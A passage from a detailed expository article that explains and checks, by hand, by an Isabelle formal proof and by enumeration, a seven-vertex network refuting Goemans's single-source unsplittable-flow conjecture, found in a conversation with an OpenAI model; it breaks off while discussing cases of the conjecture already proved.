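# The counterexample to the Dinitz-Garg-Goemans conjecture found with GPT-5.6 Pro

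## The conjecture and what a counterexample has to show

Goemans's conjecture belongs to combinatorial optimisation, the branch of mathematics that looks for the best choice among a finite but usually very large number of arrangements. It concerns networks in which one source supplies several destinations. A plan that divides shipments among several routes is easy to compute, but a carrier may have to keep each shipment whole. In January 2000, Michel Goemans, a mathematician at MIT, conjectured that a carrier can always replace a divided plan with one that keeps each shipment whole, at no extra cost, if each link may exceed its load in the divided plan by up to the size of the largest shipment.

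On 22 July 2026, Dmitry Rybin, a mathematics graduate of Russia's Higher School of Economics, posted a network of seven vertices and nine arcs for which the conjecture is false. He found it in a conversation with GPT-5.6 Pro, an OpenAI language model.

### Fractional flows and unsplittable routings

A directed network consists of vertices and arcs, which are one-way links between vertices; (p,t) is the arc from p to t. One vertex is the source, s. Some of the others are terminals, and each terminal has a demand, the amount that must reach it from s. A fractional flow may divide a terminal's demand among several paths. An unsplittable routing sends each terminal's whole demand along one path. Every unsplittable routing is therefore also a fractional flow.

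The load on an arc is the total amount that crosses it, for all terminals together. Each arc also has a nonnegative unit cost, the price of moving one unit across it. The cost of a plan is the sum, over all arcs, of the arc's load times its unit cost.

A small made-up network shows the difference. The source s has an arc to each of two depots, p and q, and each depot has an arc to each of two terminals. Terminal t1 needs 6 units and terminal t2 needs 4. Each unit sent along arc (s,q) costs 1. The other arcs are free, but (s,p) has room for only 3 units. One possible plan sends 2 units for t1 and 1 for t2 through p, and the remaining 4 units for t1 and 3 for t2 through q. Arc (s,p) then carries 3 units, arc (s,q) carries 7, and the plan costs 7.

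If each terminal must get its whole demand through one depot, only four routings remain:

| Depot for t1 | Depot for t2 | Load on (s,p) | Load on (s,q) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | p | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| p | q | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| q | p | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| q | q | 0 | 10 | 10 |

None of them stays within the old loads of 3 and 7. The first three put too much on (s,p), and the last puts too much on (s,q). Keeping shipments whole therefore requires some overload, and the theory is about how large it has to be.

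### The theorem of 1999

Avoiding overload altogether is hard even on tiny graphs. Dinitz, Garg and Goemans (1999) point out in *On the Single-Source Unsplittable Flow Problem* that two parallel arcs are enough to encode Partition, the problem of dividing a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums. Each number becomes the demand of one terminal, and each arc has a capacity of half the total. An unsplittable routing that fits within these capacities then gives a solution to Partition. Partition is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it in time polynomial in the length of the input.

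Their main theorem gets around this by accepting a limited overload. Let D be the largest single demand, let x(a) be the load that the fractional flow puts on arc a, and let y(a) be the load under an unsplittable routing. For every fractional flow there is an unsplittable routing with

y(a) ≤ x(a) + D for every arc a.

The permitted excess, here D, is the allowance, and a routing that respects it on every arc is admissible. In the example D is 6, so the limits are 9 on (s,p) and 13 on (s,q). Sending both terminals through p puts 10 units on (s,p) and breaks the limit. The other three routings are admissible. (The arcs from the depots to the terminals cause no trouble, because each of them serves one terminal and so never carries more than D.)

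The allowance is the same for every arc, regardless of its original load. An extra 6 units is a small increase for an arc with a load of 1,000, but it may leave a nearly empty arc with several times its old load. In scheduling, for example, the depots are machines, the terminals are jobs, and the load on the arc into a machine is that machine's working time. The theorem then implies that a schedule that divides jobs among machines can be turned into one with undivided jobs, without increasing any machine's working time by more than the length of the longest job.

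The allowance also could not be much smaller than D. Dinitz and colleagues describe a network with four terminals that need 0.75 units each and a fifth that needs 1. A fractional flow can serve all five with at most 1 unit on any arc, but every unsplittable routing overloads some arc by 0.75 units. In larger versions of the network, the unavoidable overload gets arbitrarily close to D.

Nobody disputes this theorem. *Single source unsplittable flows with arc-wise lower and upper bounds* (Morell and Skutella, 2021) gives a different, one-page proof, published more than twenty years after the original.

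### What Goemans added

Costs play no part in the 1999 theorem, and the algorithm behind it takes no notice of them. Skutella (2001), in *Approximating the single source unsplittable min-cost flow problem*, built an example in which the fractional flow costs 2ε, where ε can be as small as one likes, while the routing that the algorithm returns always costs at least 1. The ratio between the two costs has no upper limit. This is a defect of one algorithm, though. Some other admissible routing of the same network might well be cheap, and Goemans conjectured that one always is. In full: for every network, every set of demands, every fractional flow x and every choice of nonnegative unit costs c(a), there is an unsplittable routing y with

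y(a) ≤ x(a) + D for every arc a, and Σ c(a)·y(a) ≤ Σ c(a)·x(a),

where both sums run over all arcs.

The example satisfies this, since its fractional flow costs 7 and the two routings that each use one depot cost 4 and 6. The table also shows how low cost and the allowance can conflict. The cheapest routing puts everything on the free arc and is inadmissible, while the routing that avoids the free arc is admissible but costs 10. To refute the conjecture, someone had to find a network in which every admissible routing costs more than the fractional flow. That network could not be shaped like this example. *Single-Source Unsplittable Flows in Planar Graphs* (Traub, Vargas Koch and Zenklusen, 2023) notes that older scheduling techniques already settle the case of a source followed by two layers of vertices.

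*Convex combinations of single source unsplittable flows* (Martens, Salazar and Skutella, 2007) states the conjecture in an equivalent form without costs, namely that every fractional flow is a weighted average of admissible routings. The flow in the example is such an average, with weights 1/3, 1/4 and 5/12 on the last three rows of the table. These weights send a third of t1's demand and a quarter of t2's demand through p, as the planner chose, and the three costs average to 7. An average is never smaller than the smallest number in it, so if a flow has this form, at least one of the routings costs no more than the flow, whatever the arc costs are. If a flow does not have this form, a standard argument from convex geometry gives arc costs for which every admissible routing costs more than the flow.

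### Why the cost version mattered

Ge, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Goemans's Unsplittable-Flow Conjecture*, use freight to explain the practical interest. If a planner lets shipments divide at first, linear programming can efficiently find the cheapest plan that respects all capacities. This plan costs no more than the cheapest unsplittable routing within the same capacities, since that routing is itself a fractional flow. If Goemans had been right, the planner could then have made every shipment whole without paying more than the cheapest unsplittable routing, which is NP-hard to find, and without exceeding any capacity by more than D. The 1999 theorem gives the same bound on the overload but does not limit the cost.

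In his 2001 paper, Skutella could keep the cost down in general only by letting the old load on an arc double before adding D, which on a busy arc is far worse than adding D alone. He called it "an interesting open problem" whether the stronger bound also holds for the version with costs. Later authors proved the conjecture for restricted kinds of demands or networks, but not in general. In October 2025, Swamy, Traub and colleagues wrote in *Unsplittable Cost Flows from Unweighted Error-Bounded Variants* that it "remains wide open" even with an allowance of O(D), meaning some fixed multiple of D, such as ten times D, that works for all networks. They added that proving this much weaker statement would already count as a breakthrough. So nine months before Rybin's post, specialists had no proof for any fixed multiple of D and no counterexample for D itself.

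### Its name and its age

News reports have confused the conjecture with the theorem. Nikitas (2026), in *Το ChatGPT κατέρριψε μαθηματική εικασία 30 ετών* ("ChatGPT brought down a 30-year-old mathematical conjecture"), reported in HuffPost Greece that the "Dinitz-Garg-Goemans conjecture" had been disproved. Life.ru's *Математик из Нижнего Тагила опроверг с ChatGPT гипотезу 30-летней давности* ("A mathematician from Nizhny Tagil disproved a 30-year-old conjecture with ChatGPT", 2026) uses the same three names. Rybin's first prompt to GPT-5.6 Pro, which Ge and colleagues reprint, already asked for a counterexample to the "Dinitz Garg Goemans conjecture", so the name did not originate with journalists.

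The name "Dinitz-Garg-Goemans conjecture" could easily lead a reader to conclude that the theorem Dinitz, Garg and Goemans proved has been refuted. That theorem still holds, including in Rybin's network, where admissible routings exist but all of them cost more than the fractional flow. *A Formal Counterexample to the Cost-Preserving Single-Source Unsplittable Flow Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) avoids the confusion by naming the refuted claim after its content. Specialists mostly call the conjecture Goemans's conjecture.

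The figure of 30 years is also too high. Ge and colleagues trace the conjecture to a personal communication from Goemans in January 2000, and cite Salazar and Skutella's *Single-source k-splittable min-cost flows* (2009) for the date. Skutella reports the conjecture with the same date in the closing remarks of an earlier paper, and thanks Goemans for pointing it out. The journal received that paper in August 2000 and published it online in October 2001 and in print in 2002. January 2000 to July 2026 is twenty-six and a half years. The routing problem itself is thirty years old; the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg introduced it in 1996.

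### What a counterexample must contain

The conjecture covers every network, so one network where it fails is enough to refute it. A counterexample must specify a directed graph with its source and terminals, the demands, a fractional flow, and a unit cost for each arc. Its correctness doesn't depend on how it was found. A reader can test it with three checks.

1. **The flow is valid.** No amount is negative, and the amounts that the paths bring to each terminal add up to its demand. The loads x(a), the limits x(a) + D and the cost to beat all follow from this flow by addition and multiplication.

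2. **The list of paths is complete.** An unsplittable routing may use any path from s to a terminal, including paths on which the fractional flow sends nothing. This is the easiest place to make a mistake. Where two intended routes meet at a vertex, a shipment can arrive along one and leave along the other, and such a hybrid path may open up a cheap routing that the designer never considered.

3. **Every admissible routing costs strictly more than the flow.** Take each combination of paths, one path per terminal. Either some arc's load exceeds x(a) + D, or the total cost exceeds that of the flow. A routing that only equals the flow's cost satisfies the conjecture and sinks the counterexample. The example with two depots fails here, because of its routings at 4 and 6.

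Published versions of the conjecture differ in two details, but a counterexample to the usual statement refutes them all. Dinitz and colleagues proved that the excess on each arc is strictly less than D, whereas the usual statement of the conjecture also permits an excess of exactly D. The usual statement therefore allows more routings, so a counterexample to it also refutes the strict version. Swamy and colleagues and Traub and colleagues also ask for an efficient algorithm that finds the routing, which is impossible if the routing does not exist.

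The work in the third check depends on the number of combinations, which is the product of the number of paths to each terminal. That product can be extremely large in a large network. Rybin's network has three terminals with two paths each, so there are eight combinations.

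## The network and a check of all eight routings by hand

Rybin's network has a source s, three intermediate vertices u, v and w, and three terminals t1, t2 and t3. Terminals 1 and 3 need 15 units each and terminal 2 needs 10, so the largest demand, D, is 15. Ge and colleagues write out the full instance as these demands and the nine arcs below. Each arc's limit is its fractional load plus 15.

| Arc | Fractional load | Limit | Unit cost |
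|---|---|---|---|
| (s,u) | 24 | 39 | 0 |
| (u,v) | 14 | 29 | 0 |
| (v,w) | 9 | 24 | 0 |
| (s,t1) | 10 | 25 | 2 |
| (v,t1) | 5 | 20 | 0 |
| (s,t2) | 6 | 21 | 3 |
| (w,t2) | 4 | 19 | 0 |
| (u,t3) | 10 | 25 | 2 |
| (w,t3) | 5 | 20 | 0 |

The first three arcs form a chain from s through u and v to w. They are the shared arcs, the only ones that can carry goods for more than one terminal. Each of the other six ends at a terminal.

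In freight terms, the chain is a toll-free main road. A free side road leaves it at v for terminal 1, and two more leave it at w for terminals 2 and 3. Two toll roads run directly from the source to terminals 1 and 2, and a third leaves the main road at u for terminal 3.

### Six paths and no hybrids

Exactly two paths lead from the source s to each terminal. Only (s,u) enters u, only (u,v) enters v, and only (v,w) enters w, so there is exactly one path from s to each of these three vertices. Two arcs enter each terminal. They come from s and v for terminal 1, from s and w for terminal 2, and from u and w for terminal 3. There is only one way to reach the start of each of these arcs, so each arc gives exactly one path to its terminal.

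No path can visit one terminal on its way to another, because no arc leaves a terminal. Loops are impossible too, since every arc leads forward in the order s, u, v, w, terminals. The complete list is therefore:

| Terminal | Demand | Free route | Paid route | Cost of the whole demand on the paid route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t1 | 15 | s → u → v → t1 | s → t1 | 15 × 2 = 30 |
| t2 | 10 | s → u → v → w → t2 | s → t2 | 10 × 3 = 30 |
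| t3 | 15 | s → u → v → w → t3 | s → u → t3 | 15 × 2 = 30 |

The unit costs differ, but sending a terminal's whole demand along its paid route costs 30 for each of the three terminals. Terminal 3's paid route begins on the shared arc (s,u), while the other two paid routes use no shared arcs.

Ramos and colleagues get the same list by working backward. They find every path that starts at w, use those to find every path that starts at v, and continue back through u to s. This gives ten paths from s: the empty path, three that stop at u, v or w, and the six in the table.

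Listing every path matters because a missed path is the usual reason that constructions of this kind fail. Afrasyab (2026), in *Independence-System Realisations in Single-Source Unsplittable Flow*, warns that a proof is unsound if it considers only a short list of routes and ignores the hybrid paths that combine parts of them.

A small change to Rybin's network shows how a single hybrid path can invalidate a counterexample. Suppose an arc (s,v), again with a unit cost of 2, replaces (s,t1), so that terminal 1's paid route becomes s → v → t1. The flow sends the same amounts along the intended routes and still costs 58, and the three shared arcs keep their loads and limits. A designer who tests only the intended routes will conclude that the cheapest admissible routing costs 60 and wrongly believe that this network is also a counterexample.

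The altered network satisfies the conjecture for this flow, because the new arc also creates the path s → v → w → t2, on which terminal 2's whole demand costs 20 instead of 30. If terminal 2 takes this path, terminal 1 its free route and terminal 3 its paid route, the loads on (s,u), (u,v) and (v,w) are 30, 15 and 10, within the limits of 39, 29 and 24. The new arc carries 10 units and has a limit of 25. The total cost is 20 + 30 = 50, which is less than 58. The designer tested eight routings, but the altered network has eighteen, because terminals 2 and 3 now have three paths each.

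GPT-5.6 Pro had the same difficulty before it found the final network. Ge and colleagues describe how it designed small modules, each meant to make particular paths conflict, and then joined them into one graph. The shared arcs created additional paths, and the apparent counterexamples disappeared once the model included those paths.

Rybin's network cannot contain a hybrid path. Such a path would need a vertex that a shipment can reach in at least two ways and then leave, but the only vertices with two incoming arcs are the terminals, which have no outgoing arcs.

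A construction can allow hybrid paths if the proof covers them. Afrasyab built a larger network, for allowances smaller than D, in which each of ten terminals has three paths, so his program had to check all 59,049 routings. The same paper includes a check of Rybin's network by a program that derives the paths from the list of arcs. That program also finds six paths and eight routings.

### The fractional flow and its cost of 58

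The fractional flow divides every demand between the two routes:

| Terminal | Units on the free route | Units on the paid route | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| t1 | 5 | 10 | 10 × 2 = 20 |
| t2 | 4 | 6 | 6 × 3 = 18 |
| t3 | 5 | 10 | 10 × 2 = 20 |

No amount is negative, and each row adds up to the terminal's demand, so the flow is valid. Its total cost is 20 + 18 + 20 = 58.

The loads in the first table follow from these amounts. Each arc into a terminal carries what one route brings there. On the shared arcs several amounts add up:

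- (s,u) carries 5 units for terminal 1, 4 for terminal 2 and all 15 for terminal 3, which makes 24.
- (u,v) carries the three free-route amounts, 5 + 4 + 5 = 14.
- (v,w) carries the free-route amounts of terminals 2 and 3, 4 + 5 = 9.

A mistake is most likely in the first entry. All of terminal 3's demand goes through (s,u), because its free and paid routes both start there.

One can check the loads without using the routes, because the flow into each intermediate vertex must equal the flow out of it. Of the 24 units that enter u, 14 continue to v and 10 go to terminal 3. Of the 14 that enter v, 9 continue to w and 5 go to terminal 1. Of the 9 that enter w, 4 go to terminal 2 and 5 go to terminal 3. The source sends out 10 + 6 + 24 = 40 units, which equals the total demand.

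The fractional flow costs 58, although sending everything along the free routes would cost nothing. This doesn't affect the refutation, since the conjecture covers every fractional flow, however wasteful. But Ramos and colleagues also give each arc a capacity equal to its fractional load, and with these capacities 58 is the lowest cost that any plan can achieve, even if it divides shipments. The two arcs into terminal 1 have room for 10 + 5 = 15 units, exactly its demand, and the arcs into terminals 2 and 3 also have exactly enough room. Every arc into a terminal must therefore be full, which leaves only one possible flow.

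### The eight unsplittable routings

In each of the eight routings, every terminal takes either its free route or its paid route, and these choices determine the loads on the shared arcs. Arc (s,u) always carries terminal 3's 15 units, plus 15 if terminal 1 takes its free route and 10 if terminal 2 does. Arc (u,v) carries the demands of all terminals on free routes. Arc (v,w) carries the demands of whichever of terminals 2 and 3 take their free routes; terminal 1 never uses this arc.

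In the table, an asterisk marks a load above the limit.

| Terminals on free routes | Load on (s,u), limit 39 | Load on (u,v), limit 29 | Load on (v,w), limit 24 | Admissible | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 15 | 0 | 0 | yes | 90 |
| 1 | 30 | 15 | 0 | yes | 60 |
| 2 | 25 | 10 | 10 | yes | 60 |
| 3 | 15 | 15 | 15 | yes | 60 |
| 1 and 2 | 40* | 25 | 10 | no | 30 |
| 1 and 3 | 30 | 30* | 15 | no | 30 |
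| 2 and 3 | 25 | 25 | 25* | no | 30 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 40* | 40* | 25* | no | 0 |

The table covers only the shared arcs. Each of the other six arcs serves a single terminal and carries either nothing or that terminal's whole demand. The load on each is therefore at most 15, and the lowest limit among them is 19, so these arcs can never make a routing inadmissible.

The counterexample therefore depends on the three pairs of terminals. When both terminals in a pair take their free routes, they exceed the limit on exactly one arc by one unit, and that arc is different for each pair. Terminals 1 and 2 put 40 units on (s,u), terminals 1 and 3 put 30 on (u,v), and terminals 2 and 3 put 25 on (v,w). The counterexample needs all three limits, because if any one of these arcs had unlimited room, one pair could take its free routes and the total cost would fall to 30.

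The conflict on (s,u) is the least obvious, because terminals 1 and 2 together need only 25 units and the limit is 39. But terminal 3 uses 15 units of this arc in the fractional flow and in every unsplittable routing, whichever of its two routes it takes. That leaves 39 − 15 = 24 units for terminals 1 and 2, one fewer than they need.

If terminal 3's costly arc started at s instead of u, the fractional load on (s,u) would be only 14 and the limit would be 29. But terminal 3's flow would then avoid (s,u) whenever it used the costly arc. The 25 units for terminals 1 and 2 could then go through (s,u) at a total cost of 30, so the network would no longer be a counterexample.

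Putting all three terminals on their free routes also fails. Moving a terminal to its free route never reduces the load on a shared arc, so this routing exceeds every limit that is exceeded with only two terminals on their free routes. It exceeds the limit on (u,v) by 11 units.

At most one terminal can therefore take its free route. The other two must each take a route that costs 30, so every admissible routing costs at least 60. The fractional flow costs 58, which is less than any admissible routing, so the conjecture is false.

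Four of the eight routings are admissible, consistent with the 1999 theorem that at least one must exist. Three of them cost 60, and the fourth, which puts every terminal on its paid route, costs 90. Any weighted average of these costs is at least 60. The flow costs less than that, so it is not a weighted average of admissible routings, and the version of the conjecture without costs is also false.

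### How little room there is

A margin of one unit is enough for a proof because the numbers are exact. But the margin is so small that a single error in the fractional loads could produce a false counterexample. An allowance of 16 instead of 15 would admit all three pairs.

Changing an amount in the fractional flow by one unit can also break the counterexample. If the flow sent 5 units for terminal 2 along the free route instead of 4, the load on (s,u) would rise to 25 and its limit to 40, so terminals 1 and 2 could both take their free routes, at a total cost of 30. If it sent 3 units, the pairs would still be inadmissible, but the flow would cost 20 + 21 + 20 = 61, more than the admissible routings that cost 60.

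Changing the 5 units on the free route of terminal 1 or terminal 3 to 6 or 4 would also break the counterexample. With 6 units, the load on (u,v) would be 15 and its limit 30, which is just enough for terminals 1 and 3 together. With 4 units, the flow would cost exactly 60, and an admissible routing would have the same cost. No other whole number works for any of the three amounts if the demands, the unit costs and the other two amounts stay the same.

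## Computer checks and whether the right statement was refuted

A reader can check all eight routings by hand, but a computer check can still catch a miscopied number or an overlooked path. Anyone writing a formal proof must also state exactly which claim it refutes. This matters because a correct calculation can refute the wrong claim, such as a slightly stronger conjecture that Goemans never made.

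### The Isabelle proof

Ramos and colleagues wrote their proof in Isabelle, a proof assistant. Users write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language, and the program accepts a theorem only if it can derive the theorem from its axioms by fixed rules of logic. The Archive of Formal Proofs, an online library of Isabelle proofs, lists the entry under 22 July 2026, the day of Rybin's post, although the accompanying document is dated 7 August. The team had already checked another counterexample found with AI two days earlier, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026).

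The proof first names the graph's seven vertices and nine arcs and gives the start and end of each arc in a table. It then defines a path recursively as a list of arcs. The empty list is a path from any vertex to itself. A list that begins with arc a is a path from p to q if a starts at p and the rest of the list is a path from the end of a to q. This definition doesn't limit the length of a path or prevent it from visiting a vertex twice.

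The next theorem classifies the paths by showing that, for each terminal, a list of arcs leads there from the source if and only if it is that terminal's paid route or its free route. Both routes therefore exist in the graph, and there is no third route to that terminal.

The proof then defines the demands, unit costs, arc capacities and fractional flow. Isabelle confirms that the flow delivers every demand, that its load equals the capacity on all nine arcs, that the largest demand is 15 and that the flow costs 58. The proof uses exact real numbers, so rounding errors cannot occur.

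The central lemma is that every admissible routing has at least two paid routes. To prove it, Ramos and colleagues first derive formulas for the loads on the three shared arcs. Isabelle then checks that each of the eight combinations of choices with fewer than two paid routes breaks a limit on one of these arcs. Another lemma shows that the cost of any routing is 30 times the number of its paid routes, so an admissible routing costs at least 60.

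The rest is a proof by contradiction. An admissible routing that costs no more than the flow would have to cost at least 60 and at most 58. The entry concludes that not every feasible flow in a well-formed instance has a corresponding unsplittable routing that respects the load limits and costs no more than the flow.

### What a reader still has to inspect

Isabelle guarantees that the theorems follow from the definitions. Ramos and colleagues disclose that AI helped them with the proof engineering, but Isabelle would have rejected a faulty step whether a person or an AI wrote it. The theory file, *Dinitz_Garg_Goemans_Counterexample*, imports only Isabelle's standard library, adds no axioms and leaves no proof unfinished.

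Isabelle cannot check whether the definitions mean what a reader thinks they mean. If the table of arcs had the wrong endpoint for (u,t3), Isabelle would check theorems about a different network. A reader therefore has to compare the arcs, demands and costs with Rybin's, and read the definitions of a path, a load, a cost and an acceptable routing. The data and definitions take up only a few pages, mostly table entries.

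The final negated statement does not on its own refute Goemans's conjecture. It concerns what the entry calls path-flow instances, which specify the routes each terminal has and the arcs each route uses. The definition does not require these routes to be all the paths of a graph, or even to come from a graph.

The entry's definition can accept a network that is not a counterexample to Goemans's conjecture. One example is the altered network from the hand check, in which an arc (s,v) replaces (s,t1). If someone declared only its six intended routes, the flow would cost 58 and the cheapest admissible routing would cost 60, so the network would meet the definition and could be used to prove the same final statement. But the network also contains a hybrid path that allows an admissible routing with a cost of 50, so it does not refute the conjecture.

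Rybin's network passes because the entry also contains the theorem that classifies the paths. The instance and that theorem use the same table of routes, so the declared routes are exactly the paths of the graph. The refutation consists of both results, and the last line of the file gives only one of them.

The proof assistant is also software and can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that made Lean, another proof assistant, accept an invalid short proof of the theorem. The bug affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. Isabelle is a separate program, and checking Rybin's network by hand gives the same result.

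### A check by enumeration

The program accompanying Afrasyab's note of 27 July 2026 reads the list of arcs, finds all paths from the source to each terminal and tries every combination. For Rybin's network, Afrasyab reports that the flow costs 58 and every admissible routing costs at least 60, the same result as the Isabelle proof.

The checker stores each number as an exact fraction. This makes little difference for Rybin's network, because its data are all small whole numbers, which ordinary computer arithmetic also handles exactly. It matters more for Afrasyab's larger network, where at one setting of the allowance the flow is cheaper than the best routing by only 1/102. He also tested the checker on deliberately damaged versions of the larger network, for instance with an extra bypass or a cheap hybrid path, and it rejected them.

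Nobody has formally proved that the Python program is correct. But it and the Isabelle proof are unlikely to both be wrong and still agree, since the program tries all the combinations of paths that it finds, while the proof derives a lower bound from the number of paid routes. Both rely on a copy of Rybin's data. A copying error would affect who deserves the credit but not the refutation, because any network that passes these checks is a counterexample, even if it isn't the one Rybin posted.

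### Strict and non-strict limits

Published statements of the conjecture differ in their details, so Rybin's network could refute one without refuting all of them. Bérczi, Liu and colleagues (2026, *Weighted Equitability and Matroid-Constrained Discrepancy*) and Ge and colleagues both use the non-strict limit, under which the load on an arc may equal the fractional load plus D. Liu and Reis, however, prove a strict bound for a related assignment problem in *Weighted Chairman Assignment and Flow-Time Scheduling*.

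A small change to Rybin's flow shows how much can depend on this detail. Let terminal 2 receive 5 units along its free route instead of 4, and 5 along its paid route. The flow then costs 20 + 15 + 20 = 55, and the limits on the shared arcs rise by one unit each, to 40, 30 and 25. These are exactly the loads that the three pairs of terminals produce when both take their free routes:

| Terminals on free routes | Arc at its limit | Load | Limit | Allowed if load ≤ limit | Allowed if load < limit |
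|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | (s,u) | 40 | 40 | yes | no |
| 1 and 3 | (u,v) | 30 | 30 | yes | no |
| 2 and 3 | (v,w) | 25 | 25 | yes | no |

Under the strict limit, the cheapest remaining routing costs 60, which is 5 more than the flow does. The changed flow is therefore a counterexample to the strict version, by a wider margin than Rybin's. The hand check showed that it is not a counterexample under the non-strict limit.

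Rybin's own flow avoids this problem because every pair exceeds a limit by a full unit. The Isabelle entry defines both versions, proves the non-strict version false, and deduces that the strict version is false too.

### Limits based on the flow or on capacities

Some statements of the conjecture give each arc a capacity and let an unsplittable routing exceed that capacity, rather than the arc's load in the fractional flow, by up to D. This raises the limit on every arc that the flow does not fill. For example, the flow puts 24 units on (s,u), so if that arc had a capacity of 25, its limit would be 40 instead of 39. Terminals 1 and 2 could then both take their free routes, and the total cost would fall to 30.

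Ramos and colleagues close this gap by setting each capacity equal to the fractional load. The two kinds of limit are then identical, and the entry includes a proof of this. This is legitimate because the conjecture with capacities is supposed to hold for all capacities, including those that leave no room beyond the fractional load. The same step would turn any counterexample based on the flow into one based on capacities.

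With capacities, one could also require the routing to cost no more than the cheapest fractional flow, rather than an arbitrary one. This makes no difference here either, because these capacities permit only one fractional flow.

### Which routes count

Goemans's conjecture allows a routing to use any directed path in the graph. A proof that considers only selected routes refutes the stronger claim that a good enough routing always exists among those routes, so Goemans's conjecture could still be true. The path theorem in Isabelle and the path search in Afrasyab's program rule this out by accounting for every directed path.

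One could also restrict the routing to paths that the fractional flow uses. Rybin's flow uses all six paths, so this restriction would not remove any of the eight routings.

### Negative costs and cycles

Goemans's conjecture requires nonnegative unit costs, and Rybin's are 0, 2 and 3. Using negative costs would have been a smaller departure from the conjecture than it seems. For example, subtracting 2 from the unit cost of both arcs into terminal 1 gives arc (v,t1) a unit cost of −2. Every plan brings 15 units into terminal 1, so every plan's cost falls by 30. The flow then costs 28 and the cheapest admissible routing costs 30, so the gap is still 2.

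The same trick in reverse can remove negative costs. In his own construction, Afrasyab gives each vertex a number and adds to each arc's cost the number at its start minus the number at its end. The intermediate numbers cancel along a path, so all paths to a given terminal change in cost by the same amount. In a network without directed cycles, some choice of numbers always makes every cost nonnegative without changing the difference in cost between the flow and a routing.

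Published statements of the conjecture also differ on whether the graph may contain directed cycles. Ge and colleagues allow any finite directed graph, whereas Bérczi and colleagues state the problem only for graphs without directed cycles. Rybin's network has no directed cycles, so it refutes both versions.

The Isabelle proof confirms that there is no cycle, although it has no separate theorem about cycles. Every vertex can be reached from the source, and the formal definition lets a path repeat vertices. A cycle would therefore create infinitely many paths from the source, but Isabelle finds exactly ten.

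### A similar conjecture that the network does not refute

Goemans's conjecture is easy to confuse with one by Morell and Skutella, which also concerns unsplittable routings from a single source. They conjectured that there is always a routing whose load on every arc differs from the fractional load by at most D in either direction. Their conjecture does not involve costs.

Rybin's network satisfies the Morell-Skutella conjecture for his flow. If terminal 1 uses its free route and the other two terminals use their paid routes, the loads on the shared arcs are 30, 15 and 0, compared with 24, 14 and 9 in the flow. The load on each of the other six arcs changes by at most 10 units. No load changes by more than 15, so this routing meets the conjecture's requirement, even though it costs 60. Bérczi and colleagues refute the conjecture with different examples.

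### How specialists have treated the result

Bérczi and colleagues write that Rybin disproved Goemans's conjecture "very recently" with the assistance of AI. The four authors work at universities in Budapest and Pittsburgh and at Microsoft Research. They know the problem well, and two of them, Siyue Liu and Victor Reis, had already proved a special case of the Morell-Skutella conjecture. But they mention the refutation in a survey of related work and do not describe checking it themselves, so their citation is evidence that they accept the result, not a further verification of it.

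Ge and colleagues repeat the argument. They derive the overload on each of the three shared arcs and the comparison of 60 with 58, and conclude that the network disproves the conjecture. They then determine which other demands and flows produce counterexamples on the same graph, which would be difficult if the original calculation contained a mistake.

The counterexample was accepted quickly, even though specialists had only just described the problem as open. Ramos and colleagues cite the journal version of Traub, Vargas Koch and Zenklusen's paper on planar networks to show that recent work still treated the version with costs as open. *Mathematical Programming* published that paper online on 22 July 2026, the day Rybin posted his network.

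Bérczi and colleagues, Ramos and colleagues, and Afrasyab all cite Rybin's post on X for the counterexample. Afrasyab also cites the shared transcript of the conversation with GPT-5.6 Pro. He explains that his own use of the result relies on the reproduced network and his exact check of it, regardless of the announcement's eventual status.

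## Testing the network against the cases already proved

By July 2026, mathematicians had proved Goemans's conjecture for several kinds of demands and networks. If Rybin's instance belonged to one of these kinds, either a published proof or the check of the eight routings would contain a mistake. But each proof relies on a property that the instance lacks, and the instance's numbers often show exactly where the proof would fail.

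### Equal demands

In the simplest case, all terminals have the same demand. Measured in units of this demand, every demand is 1 and D is 1. The conjecture then follows from the classical fact that, when all demands are whole numbers, one can round the load on every arc up or down to a whole number and still have a valid flow that costs no more.

The proof shifts flow around loops. If an arc has a fractional load, there is another such arc at each of its ends, because the flow into any vertex minus the flow out of it is a whole number. Following these arcs, forward or backward, eventually leads back to a vertex already visited and closes a loop. Adding a small amount to the loop's clockwise arcs and subtracting the same amount from its counterclockwise arcs leaves the net flow at every vertex unchanged. If this raises the cost, the opposite shift lowers it, so at least one of the two shifts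 does not raise the cost. That shift continues until some load on the loop reaches a whole number. That load never changes again, because later loops contain only arcs with fractional loads. After finitely many rounds every load is a whole number, and each has changed by less than 1.

The last step is to find the paths. Every arc in use now carries at least 1 unit, which is a terminal's whole demand. One can therefore trace a path along these arcs from the source to a terminal, assign it to that terminal, subtract 1 unit along it, and repeat for the next terminal. Any flow left at the end runs in cycles, and removing it cannot raise the cost. The result is an unsplittable routing that costs no more than the original flow and exceeds that flow's load on any arc by less than D.

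Rybin's terminals need 15, 10 and 15 units, so this theorem does not apply. His graph also shows why the smaller demand matters. Terminals 1 and 3 conflict on (u,v) only if the three amounts on the free routes add up to less than 15. A terminal's share is the fraction of its demand that flows along its free route. Sending a terminal's whole demand along its paid route costs 30, so the flow costs less than 60 only if the three shares add up to more than 1. If all three demands were 15, the shares would add up to the total amount on the free routes divided by 15, and the two conditions would contradict each other. In Rybin's flow, the amounts 5, 4 and 5 add up to 14, but the shares add up to 1/3 + 2/5 + 1/3 = 16/15, because 4 units are a larger fraction of 10 than of 15.

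### Demands that divide one another

Skutella proved the conjecture for the case where each demand divides the next larger one. Morell and Skutella later used the same method to show that the loads need not fall by more than D either. The method repeats the rounding step used for equal demands, each time with a larger unit. With demands of 1, 2 and 4, for example, it works as follows.

1. Round all loads to whole numbers without raising the cost. Each load changes by less than 1. Some path to the terminal with demand 1 now carries at least 1 unit on every arc, so assign that path to the terminal and set both aside.
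2. The remaining demands are multiples of 2, so round the remaining loads to multiples of 2. They were whole numbers before, so each changes by at most 1. Assign a path to the terminal with demand 2.
3. Round what is left to multiples of 4. These loads were multiples of 2, so each changes by at most 2. The last terminal gets its path.

In total, each load changes by less than 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, which is D. For a longer chain, the limits on the changes add up to the largest demand in the same way.

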